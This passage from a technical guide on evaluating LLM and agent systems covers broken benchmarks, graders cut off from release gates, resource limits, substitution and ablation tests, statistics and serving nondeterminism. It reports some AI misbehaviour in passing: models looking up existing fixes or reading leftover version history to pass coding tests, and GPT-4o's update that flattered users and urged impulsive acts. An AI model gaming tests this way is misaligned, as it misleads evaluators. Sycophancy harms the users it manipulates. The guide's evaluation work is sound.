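OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the newer tasks were broken too. Some had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The figure was 4.1% in a review by AI agents in which a researcher made the final decision. Teams that use agents to check their tests should probably have people review the tests that the agents approve.

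An agent can also pass a test by looking up the answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, audited runs on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen much further if the model had failed every problem for which it had retrieved the fix, so the model could apparently solve many of them without it. When an agent retrieves an answer, the test doesn't measure whether it could have solved the problem itself.

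### A release gate that reported no failures

Many teams use a second language model as the grader because people cannot read every conversation. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a failure of this approach with an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's model grader reportedly flagged no failures in a batch of 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 defects.

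The companion paper, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), traces the 0% to the release gate, not to a model grader that cannot recognise a bad conversation. The gate was a separate check that produced the final pass or fail, and it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The model grader scored intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug, but no code passed its scores or notes to the gate.

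In another set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote such notes on 125, and the gate passed all 220. Of those notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The grader's form had no category for either, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate reported 121 failures, but in every one the agent had not responded.

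Zhang and colleagues conclude that the grader often detected the defects, but that the scoring form and the gate discarded its findings. The missing connection between the grader's notes and the gate is clear from the logs, but the grader's accuracy is less certain. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations from the same test generator. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they flagged 16, or 20%. The grader wrote notes on 57% of its 220 conversations. Unless the people missed most of the defects, many of the notes were false alarms, and connecting them directly to the gate would block many good conversations. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the false-alarm rate.

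The human findings needed checking too. The count of 23 comes from one analyst's review. In a later batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check, designed to refute each one, confirmed only 85.

Some of the defects are hard to grade from the last reply because they depend on several turns of the conversation. In one test, a customer who already has items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A grader has to check the cart for dairy to know whether the agent should have placed the order. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the grader the cart's contents before and after each turn, though they haven't tested this.

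*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase for measurements that look normal while a system is failing. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample comes from court records, regulatory filings and similar sources, so the share among ordinary software faults could be quite different. She also separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known type of monitor would have caught if it had been in place. The ordering agent's failure seems to be of the second kind, since the grader was already writing notes.

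A simple precaution is to give the harness some results that should pass and some that should fail, and check the final report as well as the grader's scores. A planted bad order would have exposed the disconnected gate on the first day. For the results that should pass, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, which proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct answer.

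The tester also needs to know what a score measures. AI Verify Foundation warns that "faithfulness" can mean either that the supplied documents support an answer or that they don't contradict it. If the staff assistant says "3 months" after retrieving only the travel policy, the answer fails by the first definition but passes by the second.

### Memory limits, timeouts and leftover data

Agents that write and run code need a working environment, and the harness sets how much memory and time they get. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect of resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical command-line tasks, while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Under the strictest limits, the harness stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits,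 0.5% did, and the score was 6 points higher.

Most of that gain came from letting agents use methods that need a lot of memory, rather than from fixing the crashes. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut the errors to 2.1%, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the agents that crashed had not been heading for a correct solution. Above that level, the errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of software packages and run out of memory under tight limits before writing any of the solution. Others write the calculations themselves and need far less memory.

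A crash for lack of memory is a real failure if the product will run with the same amount of memory, because the model's approach won't work there. If the limit exists only in the test, the tester should raise it and run the task again. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed memory separately from the limit at which the harness stops a task. The gap between them should be large enough to allow brief peaks but too small to change the score. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups match. Its staff saw scores change with the time of day, probably because the model's API responded more slowly at busy times, though they did not measure this properly.

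Slow responses become failures when a task has a time limit. The security company Endor Labs reported that Claude Fable 5's long reasoning caused more timeouts than any other combination of model and harness it had tested, which lowered the model's score. A report should list timeouts separately from wrong answers, because a longer limit might fix timeouts but won't fix wrong answers. It should also state how many cases the harness never ran. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. The missing 23 could shift a score by up to 4.6 percentage points.

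Data left over from an earlier test can cause failures that look like faults in the system. While developing tests for the ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke one part at a time and recorded which tests failed. Tests that list a customer's orders failed no matter which part was broken, because an order placed by one test was still in the store when the next round began. This made it look as if every part depended on the order list. The researchers noticed the problem only when they ran the intact system twice and got different results. Starting each round with a fresh copy of the software fixed it.

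Data left over from earlier runs can also help an agent. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts at the same task.

### When a different model answered

The harness may also record one model's answers under another's name. Anthropic put classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5 to screen requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the API returned a refusal for flagged requests, while Anthropic's own apps returned an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have missed it.

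Vals AI sent the requests that Fable 5 refused to Opus 4.8, and the combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%. Its overall index hardly moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so anyone watching only the index would have missed the difference. Both GPQA scores are legitimate measures of a product, with and without the fallback, but neither measures Fable 5's scientific knowledge.

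Anthropic later re-released the model with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on its programming benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June, and almost no change on professional-services tasks. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sends more harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8. The pattern of scores fits this explanation, but splitting the results by the model that answered would test it directly. This is easy if the trace records both the requested and the responding model.

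### How many requests it takes to find a rare fault

Some faults are too rare to show up in a few dozen reruns. In 2025, a bug in how Anthropic served one of its models affected about 0.8% of that model's requests at first. If each request independently has a probability p of triggering a fault, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

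For p = 0.8%, that gives 373. After only 100 requests, there is still a 45% chance of having seen nothing.

This assumes that the tester can recognise the fault when it happens. A tester who only watches the pass rate needs far more requests. Say the system normally passes 90% of the time and every affected request fails. One in ten of the affected requests would have failed anyway, so the pass rate drops from 90% to 89.28%. The number of requests needed for each version is approximately

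n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8928 × 0.1072) / (0.9 − 0.8928)²

or about 28,000. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Comparing the two versions on the same questions can reduce the number.

| Requests affected | Requests for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Requests per version to detect the drop from a 90% pass rate |
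|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | about 830 |
| 0.8% | 373 | about 28,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 174 million |

The difference is so large because ordinary failures make the rare ones hard to detect. Searching the traces for a specific sign of the fault is therefore much more efficient than waiting for the average to fall. One such sign is a question about leave with no leave policy in its context.

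When a model grader searches for failures, false alarms become a problem. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* gives an example in which an event occurs in 0.1% of cases, and a model detects 99% of the events but also flags 1% of the other cases. Ten out of eleven flags are false. If a fault occurred in 0.8% of requests, a grader with the same error rates would produce 792 correct flags and 992 false ones per 100,000 requests. Someone has to check the flagged cases by hand before reporting a failure rate.

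The guest article in AI Verify Foundation's report suggests using 10,000 prompts to test for a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. That many prompts would produce one such failure on average, but there is a 37% chance that they would produce none. Failures this rare still matter in a popular product, since a service with a million requests a day would produce about 100 of them.

These numbers are valid only if the requests are independent, which is often the weakest assumption. If a fault affects only questions about long policies, sending one question about a short policy 373 times will never reveal it. If the fault affects only one of several servers, and the system keeps sending the same user to the same server, 373 requests from a single test account may all miss it. The requests need to vary in wording, length, user and time of day, much as they do in real use.

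## Finding the faulty part by replacing one part at a time

Once a tester confirms a failure, the trace often shows where it began. But the trace of one wrong answer can't show whether the model would have used the right passage if it had received it, or how many other wrong answers the same repair would fix. To learn either, the tester has to change one thing and run the system again.

A substitution test replaces one part's output with a known-good one and keeps everything else the same. For the leave question, the tester could insert the current policy by hand where the search results normally go, then let the assembly code, the model and the output filter run as usual. If the assistant now consistently says "3 months", the passages the search originally returned caused the wrong answer. Repeating the test over a whole test set shows roughly how many more answers would be right with a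 perfect search.

The method is older than today's language models. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used it on a system that captioned photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a simple language model turned the words into 500 possible captions, and a reranker chose one. Nobody had a perfect version of any part, so the researchers paid people to correct each part's output, fed the corrections back into the system and had people rate the new captions.

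The original system wrote satisfactory captions for 57.8% of 1,000 images. Correcting only the detector raised this to 68.0%, only the language model to 59.3%, and only the reranker to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The designers had assumed the detector was most worth improving, so without the test they would probably have started there instead of with the reranker. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850.

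### Switching a part off

An ablation removes the part instead of perfecting it, so it measures what the part contributes now, while a substitution test measures what a better version could add. If the assistant's search finds the right policy for half the questions, switching it off will lose many right answers. A tester who runs only this test may conclude that the search is fine, even though perfecting it would gain many more right answers. Ablation is still the natural test for something that may be useless or harmful, such as an extra line in a prompt, and it needs no known-good output.

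An ablation that changes nothing may only mean that the part never ran. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, tested this with agents on medical tasks. They built a simple scaffold, the software that runs the loop between an agent's model and its tools. (Many papers call it a harness, but it is not the test harness that scores the results.) One of its functions summarises old history when the context fills up. In the commercial and open-source scaffolds they studied, such summaries occurred in only 2–5% of runs, so removing the function there would have had little effect.

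Wang and colleagues therefore lowered their own scaffold's input limit until summaries became necessary. Without summaries, the score of the model Qwen3.6 on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because the history overflowed the limit in 67 of 72 runs. Removing the planning tool made no clear difference to Qwen3.6's score on the same tasks, but it lowered the score of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 0.18 points, nearly to zero. GPT-OSS-120B ended its attempts much earlier without a plan.

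The tester also has to decide what to supply in place of the missing part's output. With the search switched off, the staff assistant's model could receive an empty list of passages, a note that the search found nothing, or a prompt that doesn't mention documents at all. The model might refuse to answer in one case and guess in another. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* that switching off one stage of a security gateway changed from 12 to 674 decisions, depending on the definition of "off", while replacing that stage's verdicts with a constant could change at most 152.

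### Which part to replace first

It makes sense to start with the data and leave the model until last. A model can't use a rule it never received, and a stronger model may cover up a fault in an earlier part.

| Replacement | If more answers are right | If nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passages instead of the search results | The fault is in the documents, the index, the search or the routing | The search was good enough, or a later part loses or misuses the passages |
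| A clean prompt containing the same passages as before | The assembly code cuts, reorders or clutters the context | The assembly is sound, or the passages lack the answer and no prompt can help |
| Both | The rise may exceed the two separate gains, if each fault was hiding the other | The fault is in the model, the output filter or the test itself |
| Both, with a stronger model | The original model was the limit on those questions | The fault is in the output filter or the test, or both models share a weakness |

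Each replacement bypasses every part before it, so supplying correct passages will fix the answer even when the fault was that the router never sent the question to the search. To tell a routing fault from a search fault, the tester can force the router to choose the search and leave the search results unchanged.

When retrieval takes several steps, evaluators can replace parts of it separately. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) describes a system that answers questions by combining facts from several company databases. In separate tests, the researchers gave it the right databases to search, the right plan, the right intermediate answers, and the right evidence for every step. Given the evidence, it answered 97–99% of questions correctly, so the model could read and combine facts well enough. Supplying the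 plan or the intermediate answers usually helped more than supplying the list of databases. The developers would therefore gain more from improving how the system plans its searches and carries results from one step to the next than from improving its choice of database.

The known-good output has to contain the specific evidence the model needs. *MemTrace* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, includes many failures in which a simple search had already found the right past conversation. The tested systems correctly answered at most 33.8% of the hard questions in any group, but a model answered 80–85% correctly when given the needed evidence directly. Finding the right conversation doesn't guarantee that the right sentence reaches the model. In the staff assistant, the tester should supply the paragraph with the 3-month rule, not just confirm that the results included the right policy.

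### An invented example with 200 questions

Suppose the company tests its assistant on 200 policy questions. All the numbers here are invented. The "clean prompt" is a short set of instructions followed by the full text of every passage.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 140 | 70% |
| Correct passages | 170 | 85% |
| Clean prompt | 148 | 74% |
| Correct passages and clean prompt | 184 | 92% |
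| Correct passages, clean prompt and stronger model | 190 | 95% |

Retrieval is the biggest problem. The clean prompt adds only 8 correct answers by itself, but 14 once the right passages are supplied. One explanation is that the assembly code was cutting the ends off long policies, which mattered only when the search returned the right ones.

### McNemar's test

The rise from 140 to 170 could in principle be luck. Because both arrangements answered the same 200 questions, the tester can compare them question by question:

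| | Right with correct passages | Wrong with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right as deployed | 136 | 4 |
| Wrong as deployed | 34 | 26 |

The 162 questions with the same result both times say nothing about which arrangement is better. The evidence is in the other 38. The new passages repaired 34 answers and broke 4. If the passages made no difference, random variation should push answers in both directions about equally, giving roughly 19 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split. With b answers repaired and c broken, the statistic is

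(b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 4)² / (34 + 4) = 23.7

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one of 23.7 or more about once in a million, so the gain is real. The tester should still read the 4 broken answers and rerun them a few times, in case the correct passages are causing a new problem.

Totals alone aren't enough for this test. The clean prompt's gain of 8 might come from 9 repaired and 1 broken, which gives 6.4, or from 28 repaired and 20 broken, which gives only 1.3. (With fewer than about 25 changed answers, an exact binomial test is safer than this approximation.)

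Similar totals can also hide a large change in behaviour. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran Qwen agents in two scaffolds on the same 570 cases. The results differed in 134 cases, nearly a quarter of the total, with 75 succeeding only in the first scaffold and 59 only in the second. McNemar's statistic is 1.9, and if the scaffolds were equally effective, chance would produce a higher value about one time in six. In another comparison, on one group of cases, changing the scaffold cut the share of runs in which a GLM model acted too early from 66% to 29%, but raised the share in which it failed to act at all from 1% to 37%, so the overall failure rate hardly changed.

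A difference that could be due to chance doesn't prove that two arrangements are equally good. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared AI companies' own coding scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 tasks and found no clear average advantage for either, but it states explicitly that this does not establish equivalence. For Claude Opus 4.8, the better scaffold changed with the type of work.

### Dividing the credit between two repairs

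In the invented example, the gain from each repair depends on which one the company makes first, and neither order is the correct one. If it repairs retrieval first, that repair adds 15 percentage points (from 70% to 85%) and repairing assembly adds 7 (from 85% to 92%). If it repairs assembly first, that repair adds 4 points and repairing retrieval adds 18, which also brings the total to 92%.

The Shapley value settles this by averaging over every possible order. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) traces it to 1953, when Lloyd Shapley introduced it as the unique fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. For a system with n replaceable parts, let v(S) be the score when the tester has replaced the parts in the set S. The Shapley value of part i is then

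φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other parts, including the empty set. The second bracket is the gain from replacing part i when the parts in S are already replaced. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those parts come before it.

With two parts, both fractions are one half. Retrieval gets (15 + 18) / 2 = 16.5 points and assembly gets (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5. These add up to 22 points, the whole gain from 70% to 92%.

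The Shapley value is an average, so it is more useful for reporting than for deciding what to repair next. A company with time for only one repair should compare the 15 points gained by repairing the search with the 4 gained by repairing the assembly. Once it has repaired the search, repairing the assembly adds 7 points, so that is the figure to use when deciding on the second repair.

Each added part also doubles the number of combinations to test, so n parts have 2ⁿ. Including the stronger model as a third part would require eight arrangements, and the example has only five. The model's 3 points are therefore its gain after the other two repairs, and the gain might have been larger or smaller without them.

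Researchers have computed exact Shapley values for agents with a few parts. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) replaced modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection in all combinations. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched five parts of an agent on and off in all 32 combinations. When a small Llama model answered questions that require combining several facts, with answers scored from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177. Planning had a value of −0.029, so the planning instructions made the agent slightly worse on average.

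### The ten questions that stay wrong

Ten of the 200 answers are still wrong with correct passages, a clean prompt and a stronger model. The output filter or the grader could be the cause, since neither has changed in any of the arrangements, so the questions aren't necessarily too hard. The filter might be deleting reference numbers that look like identity numbers, or the answer key might be out of date. The "correct" passages might also be incomplete, for example if an exception to the leave rule is in a separate policy for part-time staff.

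The tester should compare the 10 answers that are wrong after the change of model with the 16 that were wrong before it. A net gain of 6 could mean that the stronger model corrected 9 answers but got 3 wrong that had been right, and those 3 need a different explanation.

Fixing some failures requires adding a part that the system lacks. In the captioning study, 13.1% of captions were still unsatisfactory after every correction. One photograph showed a guitar, but the word wasn't in the system's vocabulary, so no correction could put it in the caption. In *QO-Bench* (2026), a model received every article it needed and still got 570 of 735 questions with list answers wrong, so improving the search would not have helped. When the question asked for items that met two conditions, the model returned an empty list 83 times out of 91. A system that extracted the facts into a database and used the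 database to combine them did better.

### Unrealistic substitutes

Supplying the correct passages shows the upper limit of what a better search could achieve. No real search will find the right passage every time, so the company shouldn't expect 85% from its next version. In *Tessera* (2026), supplying perfect evidence gained 133 correct answers on questions where the evidence was in the store but the ordinary search had not delivered it. The paper's improved retrieval method gained 98 of them, or 74%.

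A hand-picked passage can also help for the wrong reason, such as being longer or coming from a more relevant page. *Tessera* controls for this by inserting an arbitrary passage of similar length from the same page, which left overall accuracy at its original level. Accuracy was 16.7 to 50.3 percentage points higher with the evidence passage than with the arbitrary one, depending on the dataset. For the staff assistant, the control could be another paragraph from the current leave policy.

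Replacing one part sometimes changes more than one thing. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the model with guaranteed evidence received every necessary article plus 20 irrelevant ones, while the search covered 609 articles. As the paper acknowledges, the difference in accuracy partly reflects the difficulty of searching a much larger collection, so it doesn't compare two methods on the same documents.

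A clean prompt can also make results worse. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules for good answers to the prompt of a small Qwen model. On a test of answers with citations, the model's passes fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. If the clean prompt in the invented example had lowered the score, the original assembly code could still have been faulty. It is worth trying two or three differently worded clean prompts before ruling out the assembly code.

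### Parts that interact

Together, the two repairs in the invented example gain 6 more questions than the sum of their separate gains. Other changes gain less together because their effects overlap. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports on a coding agent improved with new memory, tools, middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps) and a new system prompt. When each was added alone to the original agent, the memory, tools and middleware gained a total of 11.1 points and the system prompt lost 2.3, which adds up to a gain of 8.8. All four together gained 7.3. The memory, middleware and prompt each made the agent check its work before finishing, so the agent with all of them wasted steps on repeated checks.

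Predicting a combined result from separate tests is therefore risky, as the retrieval experiments by Levy and colleagues also suggested. Their most extreme figure, a 72% shortfall, calls for some caution. They note that the separate tests and the best full system did not use exactly the same parts, so it wasn't a controlled test of whether gains add up.

Two faults can cancel each other out. In one example from Nushi and colleagues, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) examined 114 repairs proposed by a language model, each with a target (what to change) and an update (how much to change it). In 76 of them, correcting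 either the target or the update increased the gain from correcting the other. In six, correcting either alone made the result worse but correcting both made it better, so a tester who tried only single replacements would have rejected both corrections.

If the score falls after a part is replaced, that doesn't necessarily mean the original part was better. The tester can also try replacing two parts at once. With four parts there are six pairs to try, which is usually practical even if trying all 16 combinations is not.

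### How a stronger model hides a fault

Companies often respond to wrong answers by trying a better model. The score often rises, but this doesn't show that the old model was at fault. A stronger model may answer correctly despite a cluttered context, or may have learned in training what a missing passage would have said. The fault in the other part remains and may cause wrong answers again when the model can't compensate for it.

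In Liu's experiment, an agent using the small Llama model scored 32% higher with only tools than with all five parts. With a larger Llama model, the best combination beat the full set by 19%, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the difference almost disappeared. Testing only with Claude would not have revealed that the extra parts could interfere with one another. Only the result for the small model comes from repeated experiments, so the size of the decline across models is uncertain.

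In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took a failed run of a small agent in a simulated household and tried different repairs at several steps. Some repairs helped the small agent. When a much stronger model took over from the same points, it succeeded with or without them, so every repair appeared worthless. A tester should therefore judge a repair with the model that the product will use.

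### Agents: one change alters the rest of the run

Giving the staff assistant the correct passages changes one answer. In an agent, a different search result can lead to a different next question, as *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out, and every step after that may differ too. The tester therefore can't put the new result into the recorded run and assume the later steps would have stayed the same.

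Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how wrong that assumption is when the model is changed. The experiment used a 4-billion and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Gonuguntla stopped each recorded run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the working environment by repeating all the earlier commands, and let the other model continue. In a control run, the original model continued from the same point.

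When the larger model took over early in a run, only 3% of the later recorded states still matched, compared with 34% when it took over late. For the smaller model, the figures were 8% and 39%. Some of the mismatch was ordinary variation, since even at temperature 0 the smaller model diverged from its own recording in more than 90% of control runs, and the larger model in about half.

Changing the model sometimes changed the outcome. The larger model turned three failures into successes and the smaller one turned two successes into failures, whereas none of the 359 control runs changed outcome. Gonuguntla then tried to predict the result of each change from the new model's own recorded run on the same task. The predictions were right at least 96% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. In the five cases where either the prediction or the real run was a success, every prediction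 was wrong. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five.

Five cases are too few to show that recorded runs would rank two models wrongly, and both models were weak, solving at most 3% of the tasks in their original runs. But the evidence that the runs diverge is much stronger, since it comes from about 700 restarted runs. A tester who changes one step of an agent's run therefore has to restore the state at that step and run the agent live from there several times, alongside control runs without the change.

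### Is it the model or the scaffold?

The largest substitution replaces the whole model or the whole scaffold. Developers who test many combinations can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The cleanest design runs every model in every scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran each of five models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times per task, for 8,025 runs in total.

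Public leaderboards have far more data but many gaps. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. When a model has run in only one scaffold, nobody can tell whether its score is due to the model or the scaffold. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models.

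| Data | Model | Scaffold | Particular pairing | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% | not separated |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% | not separated |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% | not separated |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The scaffold's share fell from 38% to 14% once the data made it possible to separate the scaffold from the model. The 14% estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together, so Bulut does not treat the shares as causal effects.

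The model accounts for most of the variation in all four rows, but the shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers include. If a leaderboard lists both very weak and very strong models, the model's share will be large. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, compared a few specific alternatives and got the opposite result. Changing the scaffold around one model gained 11.0 points out of 100, while changing the model inside a scaffold gained 5.1 or 6.0. A company with a failing product should run this comparison on its own options, because an average share from a leaderboard can't show which part of the company's product is faulty.

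The best scaffold can also depend on the model. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the result often depends on whether the scaffold reports a failed action in a form the model can use. A model that makes many such errors gains more from a scaffold that catches them. On the medical calculation tasks, Wang and colleagues found that three different scaffolds scored highest across the five models, though most of the leads were too small to be certain.

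Their scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent gave an answer. In eight of ten comparisons, scores on the questions that every scaffold answered differed by only 0.02 to 0.06, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 0.54. One scaffold hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs with Qwen3.6. Before replacing the model, a tester should count the runs that ended without an answer.

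## Testing the model and the machinery that serves it

Replacing one part at a time may point to the model as the most likely source of a failure, as when the staff assistant receives the whole current policy and still answers "12 months". Training may have made the model prone to this kind of error, the provider may have switched to a different version, or the hardware or software that runs an unchanged model may have a fault. The company can work around a problem from training by changing the prompt or choosing another model, but only whoever runs the model can fix a fault in the hardware or software.

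| Suspected cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour | Send the recorded context straight to the model, many times | The error keeps coming back, whichever host runs the model |
| Changed version | Send the same contexts to the old and new pinned versions, with the same settings | The error is common with the new version and rare with the old one |
| Faulty serving | Run the same weights on another host or in a reference implementation | The error occurs on one host only |

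A pinned version is one that the provider promises not to change, and its name often includes a date. Once the provider retires an old version, nobody can run it for comparison, so it helps to save each version's answers to a fixed set of contexts while it is still available.

The tester should send the context directly first, because this bypasses the company's own code. If the error disappears, something between the assembly code and the employee may have altered the context or the answer. The cause may also be an intermittent serving fault, so the tester should send the context a few dozen times at different hours. If the error persists, the tester still needs the other two comparisons, because a changed or badly served model would fail the direct test too.

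A company that uses a closed model can't run the weights elsewhere, but it can often buy access to the same model from more than one host. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud.

### Learned behaviour: the sycophantic GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's tests.

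OpenAI had run benchmarks of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff had chatted with the model, and an A/B test had compared the ratings and habits of a small number of ordinary users with those of people on the old version. The benchmarks generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the A/B test and released it.

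OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably increased it further because they can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted these ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass it. Tests of learned behaviour therefore need at least one measure that wasn't used as a reward in training.

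Testers can write pairs of prompts that differ only in what the user hopes to hear. The first might ask for an opinion of a business plan, and the second might add that the user has already quit their job to pursue it. If the model praises the plan more highly in response to the second prompt, it is responding to the user's hopes.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Anyone who compared ChatGPT's answers from Saturday and Monday might have measured the effect of the new prompt, the old model or both. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement. OpenAI's account gives no measurements of sycophancy before or after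 the update, so it doesn't show how large the change was.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

A model can give different answers to the same context, which makes versions and hosts harder to compare. In practice, the answers vary even at a temperature of 0, which should make them identical because the model then always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word).

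Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to other people's requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size. For the same prompt, a busy server computes slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

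The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With arithmetic programs that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same. These programs were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 to 55 seconds with them, instead of 26.

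*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, like batch size, the number and type of graphics processors change a model's responses, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can redirect a long chain of thought.

When a team rents a model, a single changed answer at temperature 0 is no evidence of a new version or a broken server, so the team has to compare error rates over many requests. A team that runs its own model can switch on fixed-order arithmetic while it looks for a fault.

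### The same weights in different software

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested how much the serving software matters by running five open models in five popular serving programs and in a reference library, Hugging Face's Transformers. They kept the weights, prompts, hardware and requested settings the same, set the temperature to 0 and ran one request at a time.

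A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when run with the reference library but only 61.9% when run with the program Ollama, the largest gap in the main experiment. On the same problems, Qwen3 30B's scores varied by at most 0.1 points across all six programs.

Two hidden defaults in Ollama caused much of the DeepSeek gap. Ollama added a beginning-of-text token even when the option to send the prompt unaltered was on, and removing the token raised the score by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. This hurts step-by-step arithmetic, and switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Testers who compare hosts should therefore first check which tokens reach the model and which settings are in force, because both can differ even when the text and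 requests are identical.

After the defaults were corrected, smaller differences remained because of caching, rounding and the way each program breaks ties. None of these optimisations consistently raised or lowered scores. Total scores also understate how much the software changes the answers, because Ollama's answers differed from the reference library's on 27% of the problems. McNemar's test, which compares results question by question, works for hosts as well as repairs.

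### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

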